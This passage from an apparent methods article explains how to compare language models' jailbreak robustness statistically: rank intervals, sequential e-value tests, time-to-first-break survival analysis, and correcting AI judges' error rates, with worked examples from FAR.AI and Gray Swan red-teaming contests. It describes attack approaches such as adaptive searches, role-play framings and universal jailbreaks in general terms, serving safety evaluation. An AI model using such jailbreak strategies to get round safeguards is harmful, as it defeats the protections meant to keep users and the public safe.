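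| Model | Attack success rate | Possible ranks, attack as the unit | Possible ranks, technique as the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 11.2% | 1–3 | 1–6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 16.8% | 1–4 | 1–7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 18.4% | 1–4 | 1–6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.4% | 2–4 | 1–7 |
| Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 5–7 | 2–7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.6% | 5–7 | 1–7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.8% | 5–7 | 2–7 |

Neuhof and Benjamini found a similar effect on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. When they treated each answer as a separate unit, they could clearly distinguish all 15 models. When they treated each subject as the unit, several models' possible ranks overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth. Rewording the prompts mattered much less than changing the subjects. When they counted only differences greater than 2 points, possible ranks overlapped whichever unit they used. A jailbreak leaderboard could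 apply its margin in the same way, ranking one model above another only if it won by more than the margin.

These sets can be marginal or simultaneous. A marginal set has a 95% chance of containing the true rank of one model chosen in advance. Simultaneous sets have a 95% chance of all being correct together. As *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) explains, a marginal set uses only the comparisons that involve the chosen model, which on a 56-model leaderboard means 55 pairs instead of 1,540. A developer that picks out its best-ranked model after seeing the results needs simultaneous sets, like those in the table, because they remain valid whichever model it picks.

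Readers often want to know only whether a model is near the top. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) counts a model as certainly in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better, and certainly outside if its best possible rank is worse than k. By that rule, with the attack as the unit, Phi-4-14B is certainly in the top three, but which other two models belong there is uncertain.

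### Worse in some category, or no worse in any

A critic who claims that the candidate is less robust in at least one of five harm categories needs to correct for multiple comparisons, because any of the five tests could support the claim by chance. Holm's correction also identifies the categories in which the candidate is worse.

A developer might claim that the candidate is non-inferior in every category. This claim needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the candidate has to pass every test, as with the two one-sided tests for equivalence. If the candidate is worse by at least the margin in any category, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all.

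Requiring all five tests to pass reduces power. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, the chance that all five pass is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 96% power in each test, which takes about 72% more attacks. With true rates of 5% and a 3-point margin, the number of attacks needed per model in each category rises from 828 to about 1,420.

A claim about every category should rule out a serious weakness in any one of them, so 5% is the right level for each category's test. This is very strict for a candidate that is exactly 3 points worse in all five categories, whose chance of passing five independent tests would be about one in three million. The developer could run each test at the 55% level and still keep that candidate's chance of passing all five at 5%. But a candidate that is 3 points worse on weapons requests and far better on everything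 else would pass the looser tests about 55% of the time.

### Picking the worst technique after the test

Testers often highlight the technique that worked best against a model. That technique's observed success rate is likely to be higher than its true rate, because testers tend to pick techniques that were lucky as well as effective.

Suppose the candidate's true attack success rate is 7% for each of 20 techniques, and testers try every technique on 100 requests. The highest of the 20 observed rates will be about 12% on average. With only five techniques, the highest will be about 10%. If testers try 20 techniques on one model and five on another, the first model's highest rate will be about 2 points higher on average, even if the two are equally robust.

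The problem is worse with few requests, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, which used 30 requests and the best of 30 jailbreaks for each model. If all 30 jailbreaks had a true success rate of 10% and the testers picked the best one using the same 30 requests, its observed rate would be about 22% on average.

The bias is smaller when techniques really differ. In the invented comparison, the candidate's worst technique has a gap of 20 points, while the average gap is 2. In the clustered analysis, the estimated real variation between techniques is 5.5 points and the noise is 2.4. The best guess for the true gap is then 2 + 18 × 5.5²/(5.5² + 2.4²), or about 17 points, so the observed gap overstates the weakness only slightly.

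The simplest remedy is to choose the technique on one set of requests and measure it on another. Testers could choose the worst technique on 50 of the requests and report its rate on the other 50, or preferably on 100 new ones. The new estimate is unbiased because luck in the first set doesn't affect the second.

Testers who can't run more attacks can use simultaneous intervals instead. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 techniques, each interval extends 3.02 standard errors on either side of the estimate, rather than 1.96. Suppose the technique with the 20-point gap has 23 requests that break only the candidate and three that break only the reference. Its ordinary 95% interval is 11 to 29 points, and its simultaneous interval is 6 to 34. The wider interval is valid even if testers pick the technique after seeing the results, and it still excludes zero.

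Reports should give the result for every technique. Maple and colleagues recommend this for different versions of an attack, and note that it takes little extra work because anyone who reports the best version has already run the others.

Singling out models has the same effect as singling out techniques. Gray Swan's summary of its November 2026 public contest, in which people attacked 24 models, singles out the hardest to break (GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts) and the easiest (Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%). If 24 models all had a true attack success rate of 3% and each faced 1,000 independent attempts, the highest and lowest observed rates would differ by about 2 points on average, and an uncorrected test of that gap would usually be significant. A 2-point gap between the extremes of such a contest would therefore be weak evidence that the two models differ, but the 11.1-point gap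 in Gray Swan's contest is much too large to explain this way.

### Checking results before the test is finished

Checking the same comparison repeatedly as results come in also raises the chance of a false finding. Suppose testers plan to send 2,000 attacks to each model but check for significance after every 400, and stop as soon as they find it. If the models are equally robust, the chance of a false finding is about 14% instead of 5%. It rises to about 25% with 20 checks, and approaches 100% if testers keep adding attacks and checking indefinitely. A developer who keeps adding attacks until a candidate passes a non-inferiority test raises the chance of a false pass in the same way.

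*Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) notes that testers routinely stop evaluations early because each query costs money. Stopping when the budget runs out does no harm if the decision doesn't depend on the results, but the standard p-value becomes invalid if testers use the results to decide whether to continue.

Drug researchers deal with this by planning the checks in advance and using stricter limits for each one, in what they call a group-sequential design. Two common versions spread the 5% error across the checks differently:

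| Attacks per model | Pocock limit for the p-value | O'Brien-Fleming limit for the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 800 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 1,200 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 1,600 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming versions both keep the overall chance of a false finding at 5%. Pocock makes it easier to stop early, but for the same power it needs a maximum number of attacks about 23% larger than a test with one final analysis. O'Brien-Fleming needs only about 3% more, because it leaves most of the allowed error for the final analysis.

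Berry Consultants, a firm that designs clinical trials, similarly estimates that interim checks often reduce power by 1–3 percentage points unless researchers enrol slightly more patients. In its example, a 200-patient trial with about 83% power becomes one that can stop at 100 patients, or at several later points, and continues to 220 if necessary. For jailbreak tests, the O'Brien-Fleming stopping rule is usually the better choice, since a large gap between models will show up early anyway and a small one needs the full sample.

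Anytime-valid tests go further and let testers check after every attack and stop whenever they like. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) finds that the savings in time and data often outweigh the extra computation. These tests usually use an e-value, a running measure of the evidence against the null hypothesis. For a paired jailbreak comparison, testers could calculate one like this:

1. Start at 1.
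2. Multiply by 1.2 whenever an attack breaks only the candidate.
3. Multiply by 0.8 whenever an attack breaks only the reference model.
4. Declare the candidate less robust if the product ever reaches 20.

If the models are equally robust and the attacks are independent, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the product's expected value stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, which *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives as the basis of these tests, the chance of such a product ever reaching c is at most 1/c. The chance of it ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 5%, however often the testers check.

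In the invented comparison, 80 attacks broke only the candidate and 40 broke only the reference, so the final e-value is 1.2⁸⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 290. If the breaks had arrived in a steady two-to-one ratio, the testers could have stopped after about 64 of the 120 discordant attacks. The option to stop early somewhat reduces the test's power. With 120 discordant attacks, the e-value reaches 20 only if the split is at least 74 to 46, while an ordinary one-sided test needs 70 to 50.

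Stopping early also makes the observed difference too large on average, since testers are more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the gap. Testers who stop early should therefore use an interval designed for sequential tests.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) argues that e-values control false findings even when testers choose each new input based on earlier results, as red-teamers do. But the calculation still has to account for clustering. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* combines related results into independent blocks and updates the e-value once per block, because putting related items in random order doesn't make them independent.

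In the invented comparison, each technique would be a block. A simple e-value starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.2 for each technique with more breaks on the candidate and by 0.8 for each with more on the reference. The candidate did worse on 12 techniques, better on five and the same on three, so the e-value is about 2.9. To support a claim about techniques in general, the testers would have to keep adding techniques. If the results stayed in the same proportions, they would need about 56 techniques in total for the e-value to reach 20.

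## Attackers who adapt, and time or cost to the first break

In the invented comparison, both models face the same 2,000 attacks regardless of what succeeds. Real attackers drop techniques that fail and keep using the ones that work. One of the 20 techniques broke the candidate but not the reference model on 23 of the 100 requests. Once attackers find that technique, they can expect to succeed on at least 23% of requests like these, so the candidate's 7% average understates the risk from them.

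### Why fixed lists mislead

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They tuned their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The papers that introduced the defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Against two of the prompt-injection defences, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

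The gap exists partly because developers patch attacks that circulate widely. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, adapted public techniques instead of copying them because they expected exact copies to work less well. A fixed list of attacks therefore partly measures which attacks each developer has already seen. It also tends to make a model look worse if the techniques on it were developed against that model.

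Adaptive tests are harder to compare, however, because each model faces different attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that their rates aren't necessarily comparable across defences, since they used different benchmarks for some of them. They also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence would fail, not how much work that would take. This is the usual standard in computer security, but it can't rank two models that both fail eventually. NIST describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and every model broke at least once. To compare such models, testers have to measure how often or how quickly they break.

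### Matching the effort

An effort-matched comparison lets the attacks differ between the models but keeps the attackers' resources the same. Four things should be equal:

- **Budget.** Attackers get the same hours, money or number of queries for each model, including preparation. If they spent months refining their tools against the reference model, the effort isn't equal even if the test gives both models 20 hours.
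- **Skill.** The same people attack both models, or testers assign people to models at random.
- **Access.** Attackers have the same control over the model's instructions and see the same information about why an attempt failed. If one service suspends suspicious accounts and the other doesn't, the test compares the services as well as the models.
- **Stopping rule.** Attackers stop at the first break or at a limit fixed in advance. If they give up early whenever a model seems hard, the results will depend on their patience.

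Testers also need to define what kind of break ends the search. A break on a single request may take minutes, while a universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in some area of misuse, may take days.

### Time to the first break

Suppose testers assign 20 red-teamers at random, ten to each model. Each works alone until they find a universal jailbreak or reach 20 hours.

| | Reference | Candidate |
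|---|---|---|
| Hours to the first break | 3, 6, 9, 14, 18 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 10, 13, 16 |
| Red-teamers with no break at 20 hours | 5 | 2 |
| Total hours worked | 150 | 98 |
| Share with no break after 5 hours | 90% | 60% |
| Share with no break after 10 hours | 70% | 40% |
| Share with no break after 20 hours | 50% | 20% |

Seven red-teamers found no break within 20 hours. Their times are censored, meaning the testers know only that each would have needed longer. Leaving them out gives average times of 10 hours for the reference and 7.25 for the candidate. Counting them as breaks at 20 hours gives 15 and 9.8. Both methods make the models look easier to break than they are, and the error is larger for the reference because more of its times are censored.

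Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients still alive when a study ends, handles such times properly. A survival curve plots the share of red-teamers who haven't yet found a break against the hours worked. When everyone has the same limit, testers can calculate this share directly from the counts, as in the table. When some people leave early, the Kaplan-Meier method adjusts the curve by multiplying it, at each break, by the share of the remaining red-teamers who didn't find one. For example, if one of the reference model's red-teamers had fallen ill at hour 8, seven would have remained at hour 9, and the break at that hour would have lowered the curve from 80% to 80% × 6/7, or 69%.

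The hazard is the chance of a break in the next hour for someone who hasn't found one yet. If it stays constant, waiting times follow an exponential distribution, and the best estimate of the hazard is the number of breaks divided by the total hours, including censored hours. That gives 5/150, or 3.3% an hour, for the reference and 8/98, or 8.2%, for the candidate. The hazard ratio is 2.45, so red-teamers break the candidate about two and a half times as fast.

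A single hazard ratio is a fair summary only if the ratio stays about the same for as long as the attacks continue. A candidate might break quickly under a well-known technique but resist everything else better than the reference does. The two survival curves would then cross, and which model is more robust would depend on how long attackers persist.

The same method works if testers record dollars or attempts instead of hours. Dollars are convenient for automated attacks, but the total depends on prices. If a developer doubles what it charges per query, its model becomes twice as expensive to break without becoming any more robust.

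### Why breaks determine precision

With b_R breaks of the reference model and b_C of the candidate, the standard error of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio is approximately

SE = √(1/b_R + 1/b_C)

The standard error of the log hazard ratio is √(1/5 + 1/8) = 0.57, and the 95% interval for the hazard ratio runs from about 0.8 to 7.5. That interval includes 1, so after 248 hours of skilled work the testers can't say which model is more robust.

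Extra hours make the comparison more precise only if they produce more breaks, because the hours don't appear in the formula. If both models had been ten times harder to break, and the same 13 breaks had taken 2,480 hours, the interval would have been the same.

If the breaks are split about evenly between the two models, 80% power requires a total of 4 × 7.85/(ln h)² breaks, where h is the true hazard ratio. Detecting a doubling takes about 65 breaks, similar to the 60 to 70 needed to detect a doubled attack success rate. Detecting a tripling takes 26, and a ratio of 1.5 takes 191. Showing that an equally robust candidate doesn't break twice as fast as the reference also takes about 65. If each break takes an expert a day, few testers will collect that many.

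If nobody breaks a model, the formula fails because it divides by zero, but testers can still set a lower limit on the average time to a break. If the hazard is constant, the rule of three puts that limit at about H/3 after H hours without a break, with 95% confidence. There is no upper limit, because the model might never break.

### Ten minutes against seven hours

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, compares two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert red-teamer needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the first and more than seven hours for the second, which the institute describes as about 40 times as much effort. The report mentions one universal jailbreak for each system and gives no interval for the ratio.

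With one break per model and a constant hazard, testers can calculate the uncertainty exactly. If the two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes more than r times as long as the first is 1/(1 + r). The p-value for a 40-fold gap in either direction is therefore 2/41, or 0.049.

If each waiting time is divided by its true average, the ratio of the two results follows an F distribution with 2 and 2 degrees of freedom, 95% of which lies between 1/39 and 39. Dividing and multiplying the observed ratio of 40 by 39 therefore gives a 95% interval from 40/39 to 40 × 39, or about 1.03 to 1,560. The second system could be anywhere from barely harder to break than the first to more than a thousand times harder.

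With b breaks per model, the distribution has 2b and 2b degrees of freedom, and the interval narrows quickly:

| Breaks per model | Smallest significant ratio | 95% interval for an observed 40-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 1.03 to 1,560 |
| 2 | 9.6 | 4.2 to 384 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 6.9 to 233 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 11 to 149 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 16 to 99 |

A second break of each model would have raised the lower limit from 1.03 to 4.2.

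The result for one break per model also depends on assuming a constant hazard. If red-teamers always have to solve two problems in turn, each with its own exponential waiting time, the total time varies less, and one break gives the interval in the second row. But if some red-teamers or starting ideas are much better than others, waiting times vary more. For example, if the hazard varies between tests according to an exponential distribution, the p-value for a 40-fold gap rises from 0.049 to 0.14. Such variation is likely, since Feng and colleagues had to let the chance of success vary between requests in their model to predict the results of repeated attacks accurately.

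Another problem is selection, because the institute had studied more than 30 systems and used this pair as an example of progress. If ten equally robust models each break once, the longest time to a break will be more than 40 times the shortest in about half of cases. A gap of this size is therefore unremarkable if someone picks the pair after seeing all ten results.

Other evidence also suggests that the second system was harder to break. The first fell to a publicly known vulnerability, while the second required a new jailbreak. In later tests, UK AISI also found that some systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks and others took specialists many hours to break. The direction of the gap is therefore credible, but 40 is not a reliable estimate of its size. The institute says the report isn't meant to compare specific models.

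The gap also applies only to biological misuse, which some developers defend more heavily than anything else. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. That 30-fold difference is almost as large as the gap between the two systems.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Automated search can produce far more breaks. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested four leading models with 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play framings and text encodings. They assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. They tried each combination on eight requests in each of five areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber). Combinations that worked on at least half of the requests in an area were tried on 24 more, and those that passed this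 stage were tried on the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | 95% Wilson interval | Cost per jailbreak found | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 50 to 80 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 11 to 28 | $278 | 231 |
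| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 to 4 | over $14,200 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 to 4 | over $14,200 | 0 |

The report gives Wilson intervals for the counts but no intervals for the costs. The cost per jailbreak is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so dividing the spending by the limits for the count gives a rough interval of about $46 to $74 for Grok and $177 to $440 for Gemini. These costs are averages, so an attacker who spent the average of $58 on Grok would still have about a 37% chance of finding nothing.

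The Wilson intervals treat the 1,000 combinations as independent, but all of them build on the same 23 core strategies, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap between the two models that were jailbroken and the two that weren't. Assuming independent combinations, if Gemini and Claude were equally robust, the chance of all 18 jailbreaks falling on one of them would be less than one in 100,000. The test can't rank Claude against GPT, because neither was jailbroken.

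In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold. That range compares the $58 per jailbreak that testers spent with a calculated lower limit of $14,200. The same limit appears for Grok in biology, where the random search found nothing. But 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,700 for all five areas together. By the rule of three, spending that much without a break would support a lower limit of only about $1,200.

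The most likely explanation is that the limit assumes an expensive test of almost every combination. Timm and colleagues estimate costs for an attacker who first screens each combination on eight requests, and for one who goes straight to a full test of 103 requests. Screening cuts the estimated cost for Grok in chemistry from $719 to $102, but the limit for unbroken models is $14,200 either way. If few combinations pass the screen, as seems likely for an unbroken model, an attacker who screens should need far less than $14,200 to search the same number of combinations.

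The counts support a more cautious comparison. With no jailbreaks in 1,000 independent combinations, the true rate for Claude or GPT is below about 0.3%. Grok's observed rate is 21 times that limit, and Gemini's is six times. The report also recalculates the costs under many assumptions and finds the same order of models each time. This check is useful but doesn't measure sampling error, because every recalculation uses the same 1,000 combinations.

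The size of the gap also depends on the attacker's skill. Among the random combinations, universal jailbreaks were 3.5 times as common for Grok as for Gemini (6.3% against 1.8%). Among the expert's combinations, they were only 1.7 times as common (77% against 46%), although the gap in percentage points was much wider. All 500 expert combinations came from one red-teamer, so another expert might have produced a different ratio.

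The test isn't adaptive in the sense of Nasr and colleagues, because no attack changed in response to what a model did. FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for later because they cost too much to run on this scale. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up against a large fixed pool of attacks. This is good evidence that they are more robust to those attacks than Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but weak evidence about how long either would last against a determined expert.

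### Gray Swan's contests

Public contests use large numbers of adaptive attackers. In the November 2026 contest run by the security company Gray Swan, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, each a single message to a model, and 157,308 of those attempts were breaks. The 24 models' break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, but the contest summary gives no uncertainty intervals for these rates.

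The gap between these two models is about 38-fold, close to the UK institute's figure but based on far more breaks. If the attempts were spread evenly over the contest's 26 models, GPT-6.1 Terra had about 660 breaks and Nemotron about 25,000. The naive 95% interval for the ratio is then about 35 to 41. Rounding alone allows a wider range, because a rate reported as 0.3% could be anything from 0.25% to 0.35%.

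The naive interval is too narrow because the breaks cluster by person. Only 1,179 participants found any, an average of 133 each, and someone who finds a working technique can reuse it. Even if this clustering multiplied the variance by 20, the interval would be about 27 to 54, so sampling error would still not explain the difference between the top and bottom of the ranking. This does not establish the order of models that are closer together.

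Gray Swan (2025) published the number of breaks and chats for each of 22 models in an earlier contest, so readers can check such a pair. Participants broke Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.47% of chats with its reasoning mode on and 1.61% with it off. With more than 100,000 chats for each version, the naive p-value, which treats chats as independent, is 0.004. But a design effect of 2.2 would make the difference non-significant, and the design effect could easily be larger because participants each held hundreds of chats.

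The break rate per message also depends on what the attacker does after the first break, unlike the time to the first break. Suppose two models each take 200 messages to break. If the attacker stops there on one model, its break rate is 0.5%. If the attacker reuses the same jailbreak on the other model and gets 50 more breaks in 50 messages, its rate is about 20%, even though both models took the same number of messages to break the first time.

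The 2025 contest awarded prizes for the number of different breaks and for being first to break a particular model in a particular way. Participants held 118,905 chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 57,382 with Llama 3.1 405B, although Llama broke more than three times as often as Claude. Given these prizes, they may have moved on from Llama once they had the breaks they needed. Equalizing effort would have required a fixed allowance for each person on each model.

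The top five participants all finished with exactly 924 different breaks. The contest had 44 target behaviours, and 924 is 21 × 44, so each of the five had probably broken 21 of the 22 models on every behaviour. Gray Swan ranked them by speed. Speed is also the only measure that could distinguish the models when attackers are this good.

### Practice and uneven skill

Attackers improve as they work, so the order in which they attack the models affects the comparison. Suppose the reference and candidate models are equally robust, and a newcomer takes 10 hours to break either one but only 6 hours after practising on the other. If everyone attacks the reference first, the candidate will seem 1.67 times as easy to break. Testers can correct this by having half of the red-teamers start with each model. The ratio of reference time to candidate time is then 10/6 for one half and 6/10 for the other,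 and their geometric mean is 1.

Having everyone attack both models also evens out differences in skill, but the correction for order works only if practice helps equally in both directions. It may not, because a jailbreak that defeats the harder model may work immediately on the easier one but not the other way round. If so, testers should analyse only each person's attacks on the first model they faced. This discards half the data, but the random assignment still makes the comparison fair.

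In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 near the end. Its break rate was 2.50% over 13,958 chats, almost identical to o1's 2.56% over 80,895. By then, participants had weeks of practice and a stock of attacks that had worked on other models, which would tend to raise o3's rate. They had less time to develop attacks specifically for o3, which would tend to lower it. These effects may not cancel, and a confidence interval accounts for neither. Practice could also have affected the UK institute's comparison. If its red-teamers improved during the six months between the two tests, the 40-fold gap understates the difference between the systems.

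Red-teamers' skill is hard to judge in advance. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Random assignment is therefore safer than matching red-teamers by their qualifications. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because the tests require more technical expertise. A lower break rate in a later contest could thus reflect a change in the attackers as well as better models.

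Automated attackers avoid some of these problems. Testers can start the same program on each model with no memory of the other, and repeat the search until they have enough breaks. They still have to make sure that the program's developers didn't tune it on only one of the two models.

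## When the judge errs more on one model than the other

All the calculations so far assume that the judge's verdicts are correct. In the invented comparison, a judge counted 100 of the reference model's responses and 140 of the candidate's as breaks. If the judge mistakes harmless responses for breaks more often on the candidate than on the reference model, some or all of the 2-point difference may come from the judge's errors.

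### How judge errors change an attack success rate

Two error rates describe a judge. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real breaks that it counts as breaks. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other responses that it wrongly counts as breaks. If p is a model's true attack success rate, the judge will on average report

observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

When breaks are rare, nearly all responses belong to the second group, so even a small false-positive rate matters a lot. Suppose the judge's true-positive rate is 90% on both models, but its false-positive rate is 1% on the reference and 3% on the candidate. The observed rates of 5% and 7% could then have come about like this:

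| | Reference | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Real breaks in 2,000 attacks | 90 | 92 |
| Real breaks that the judge catches | 81 | 83 |
| Other responses that it counts as breaks | 19 | 57 |
| Total counted as breaks | 100 | 140 |

The judge's mistakes account for 38 of the candidate's 40 extra breaks. Yet most people would consider the judge's accuracy excellent, since it correctly labels 98.6% of the reference model's responses and 96.7% of the candidate's.

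A larger sample doesn't help. With 200,000 attacks per model, the observed difference would still be about 2 points, and the naive interval would shrink to 1.85–2.15 points, even though the true difference is 0.1. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated tests of 1,000 answers with a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. The ordinary 95% intervals almost never contained the true score, except at the few true scores where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

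Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly, but the observed rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a true-positive rate of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on the first model, and 90% and 30% on the second. The second model's observed rate is higher because more of the judge's errors on it are false positives.

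If a judge has the same error rates on both models, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, so it has the same direction but is smaller. For example, a judge with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 10% would turn a true loss of 4 points into an observed loss of 2. A candidate outside a 3-point margin could therefore pass, as it could when failed calls count as refusals. Kaplan is thus only partly right that biases shared across both models cancel in a comparison unless the change in behaviour falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. Equal error rates are also more plausible for two versions of one model, which Kaplan compared, than for models from different developers.

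### Evidence that errors depend on the model

Models refuse and comply in different styles, and judges misclassify some styles more often than others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 often gave a distinctive kind of safe response. A rule-based judge and a judge built on GPT-4 both frequently mistook this response for a break, but they rarely made this mistake on other models. In the same study, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge put the success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT put it at 64% and 36%.

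*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides more direct evidence, with human labels for 6,642 responses from four open models under five kinds of attack. For plain requests, HarmBench's judge matched the human labels on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

Judges do better on a whole test than the researchers' conclusion that they perform little better than chance suggests. People labelled only responses that another AI judge had already marked as harmful, and the analysis balanced these so that half were actually harmful. This leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The study provides stronger evidence that a judge's errors depend on the combination of model and attack. The researchers also found requests on which several judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong, so a panel of AI judges can't replace human labels.

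Repeated tries make false positives worse. A best-of-20 test might count a request as broken when the judge flags any of 20 responses. If false positives are independent, a model that never breaks would then have an observed attack success rate of 18% when the judge's false-positive rate is 1% per response, and 46% when it is 3%. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the technique that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

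### Correcting the two rates

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The corrected rate is (5 − 1)/(90 − 1), or about 4.5%, for the reference model and (7 − 3)/(90 − 3), or about 4.6%, for the candidate. The difference falls from 2 percentage points to 0.1.

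The correction works only if testers measure the error rates on each model separately. If they measured them only on the reference model and used the same figures for both, the false-positive rate would cancel when they subtracted one corrected rate from the other. The corrected difference would be 2/0.89, or 2.25 points, so the correction would have enlarged a difference that was almost entirely false.

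*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but an AI judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using a separate set for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, because the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

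Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each model, along with the gap between the two models' values. When TPR − FPR is small, the correction is unstable because it divides by that value. When the gap is large, the two models should not be corrected with the same error rates. But the judge's errors can still distort the comparison when the gap is zero. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, TPR − FPR is 60 points for both models, and the observed rates still differ by 14 points. Testers should therefore compare the true-positive and false-positive rates themselves, which Fiedler's reporting checklist also includes.

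### How the labels enter the interval

Testers estimate the error rates by having people label some of each model's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose people label another 840 responses from each model and find 40 breaks and 800 non-breaks in each set. The judge catches 36 of the 40 breaks in each set, but wrongly flags 8 of the reference model's non-breaks and 24 of the candidate's.

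These estimates are uncertain too, and that uncertainty belongs in the final interval. Lee and colleagues give the variance of a corrected rate. With r for the observed rate, p for the corrected rate, n for the number of judged attacks, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled breaks and non-breaks, it is

[r(1 − r)/n + p² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

The first term comes from the sample of attacks and the other two from the labels. In the invented comparison, the standard error of the corrected difference is 1.20 points, up from 0.75, and the 95% interval runs from −2.2 to 2.4 points. The attacks and the labels contribute about equally to this standard error. Even with unlimited attacks, it would not fall below 0.84 points unless the testers labelled more responses.

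This calculation treats the attacks as independent. To account for clusters, testers can adapt the method of *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used an AI judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. In each of 10,000 simulated repetitions, the researchers resampled whole papers, drew new values for the judge's two error rates from their estimated distributions, and applied the correction. Jailbreak testers would resample whole techniques instead and draw separate error rates for each model. In the invented comparison, accounting for clustering by technique raises the standard error to about 1.7 points, which is too large to show non-inferiority with a 3-point margin.

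### How many labels a small margin needs

Suppose both models have a true rate of 4.5%, the judge has the error rates above, and the testers can run as many attacks as they like. The table shows how many randomly chosen responses people would have to label per model for an 80% chance that the 95% interval shows non-inferiority. The last column is for testers who rely on human labels alone.

| Margin | Labels per model with the judge | Labels per model without it |
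|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 520 | 750 |
| 2 points | 1,160 | 1,690 |
| 1 point | 4,640 | 6,750 |

Using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by less than a third, even though it classifies more than 96% of responses correctly. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for its corrected results to do better than human labels alone. If the judge is equally good at recognising breaks and non-breaks, the required accuracy is 85% when half of all attacks succeed, about 96% when 5% succeed, and about 99% when 1% succeed.

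When breaks are rare, people who label a random sample of responses spend most of their time reading refusals. A better plan for the invented comparison is to have people read all 240 responses that the judge counted as breaks, which removes every false positive. The remaining uncertainty is in the number of breaks that the judge missed (about nine per model here), which the testers can estimate from a random sample of the responses that the judge passed as safe.

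With the same total of 1,680 labels, this leaves 720 for each model's unflagged responses. The labels then add about 0.3 points of standard error instead of 0.84, and the total standard error falls from 1.20 to about 0.7 points, again treating the attacks as independent. Skipping the unflagged sample would avoid most of the labelling, but a model whose breaks are hard for the judge to recognise would then look more robust than it is.

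### Prediction-powered inference

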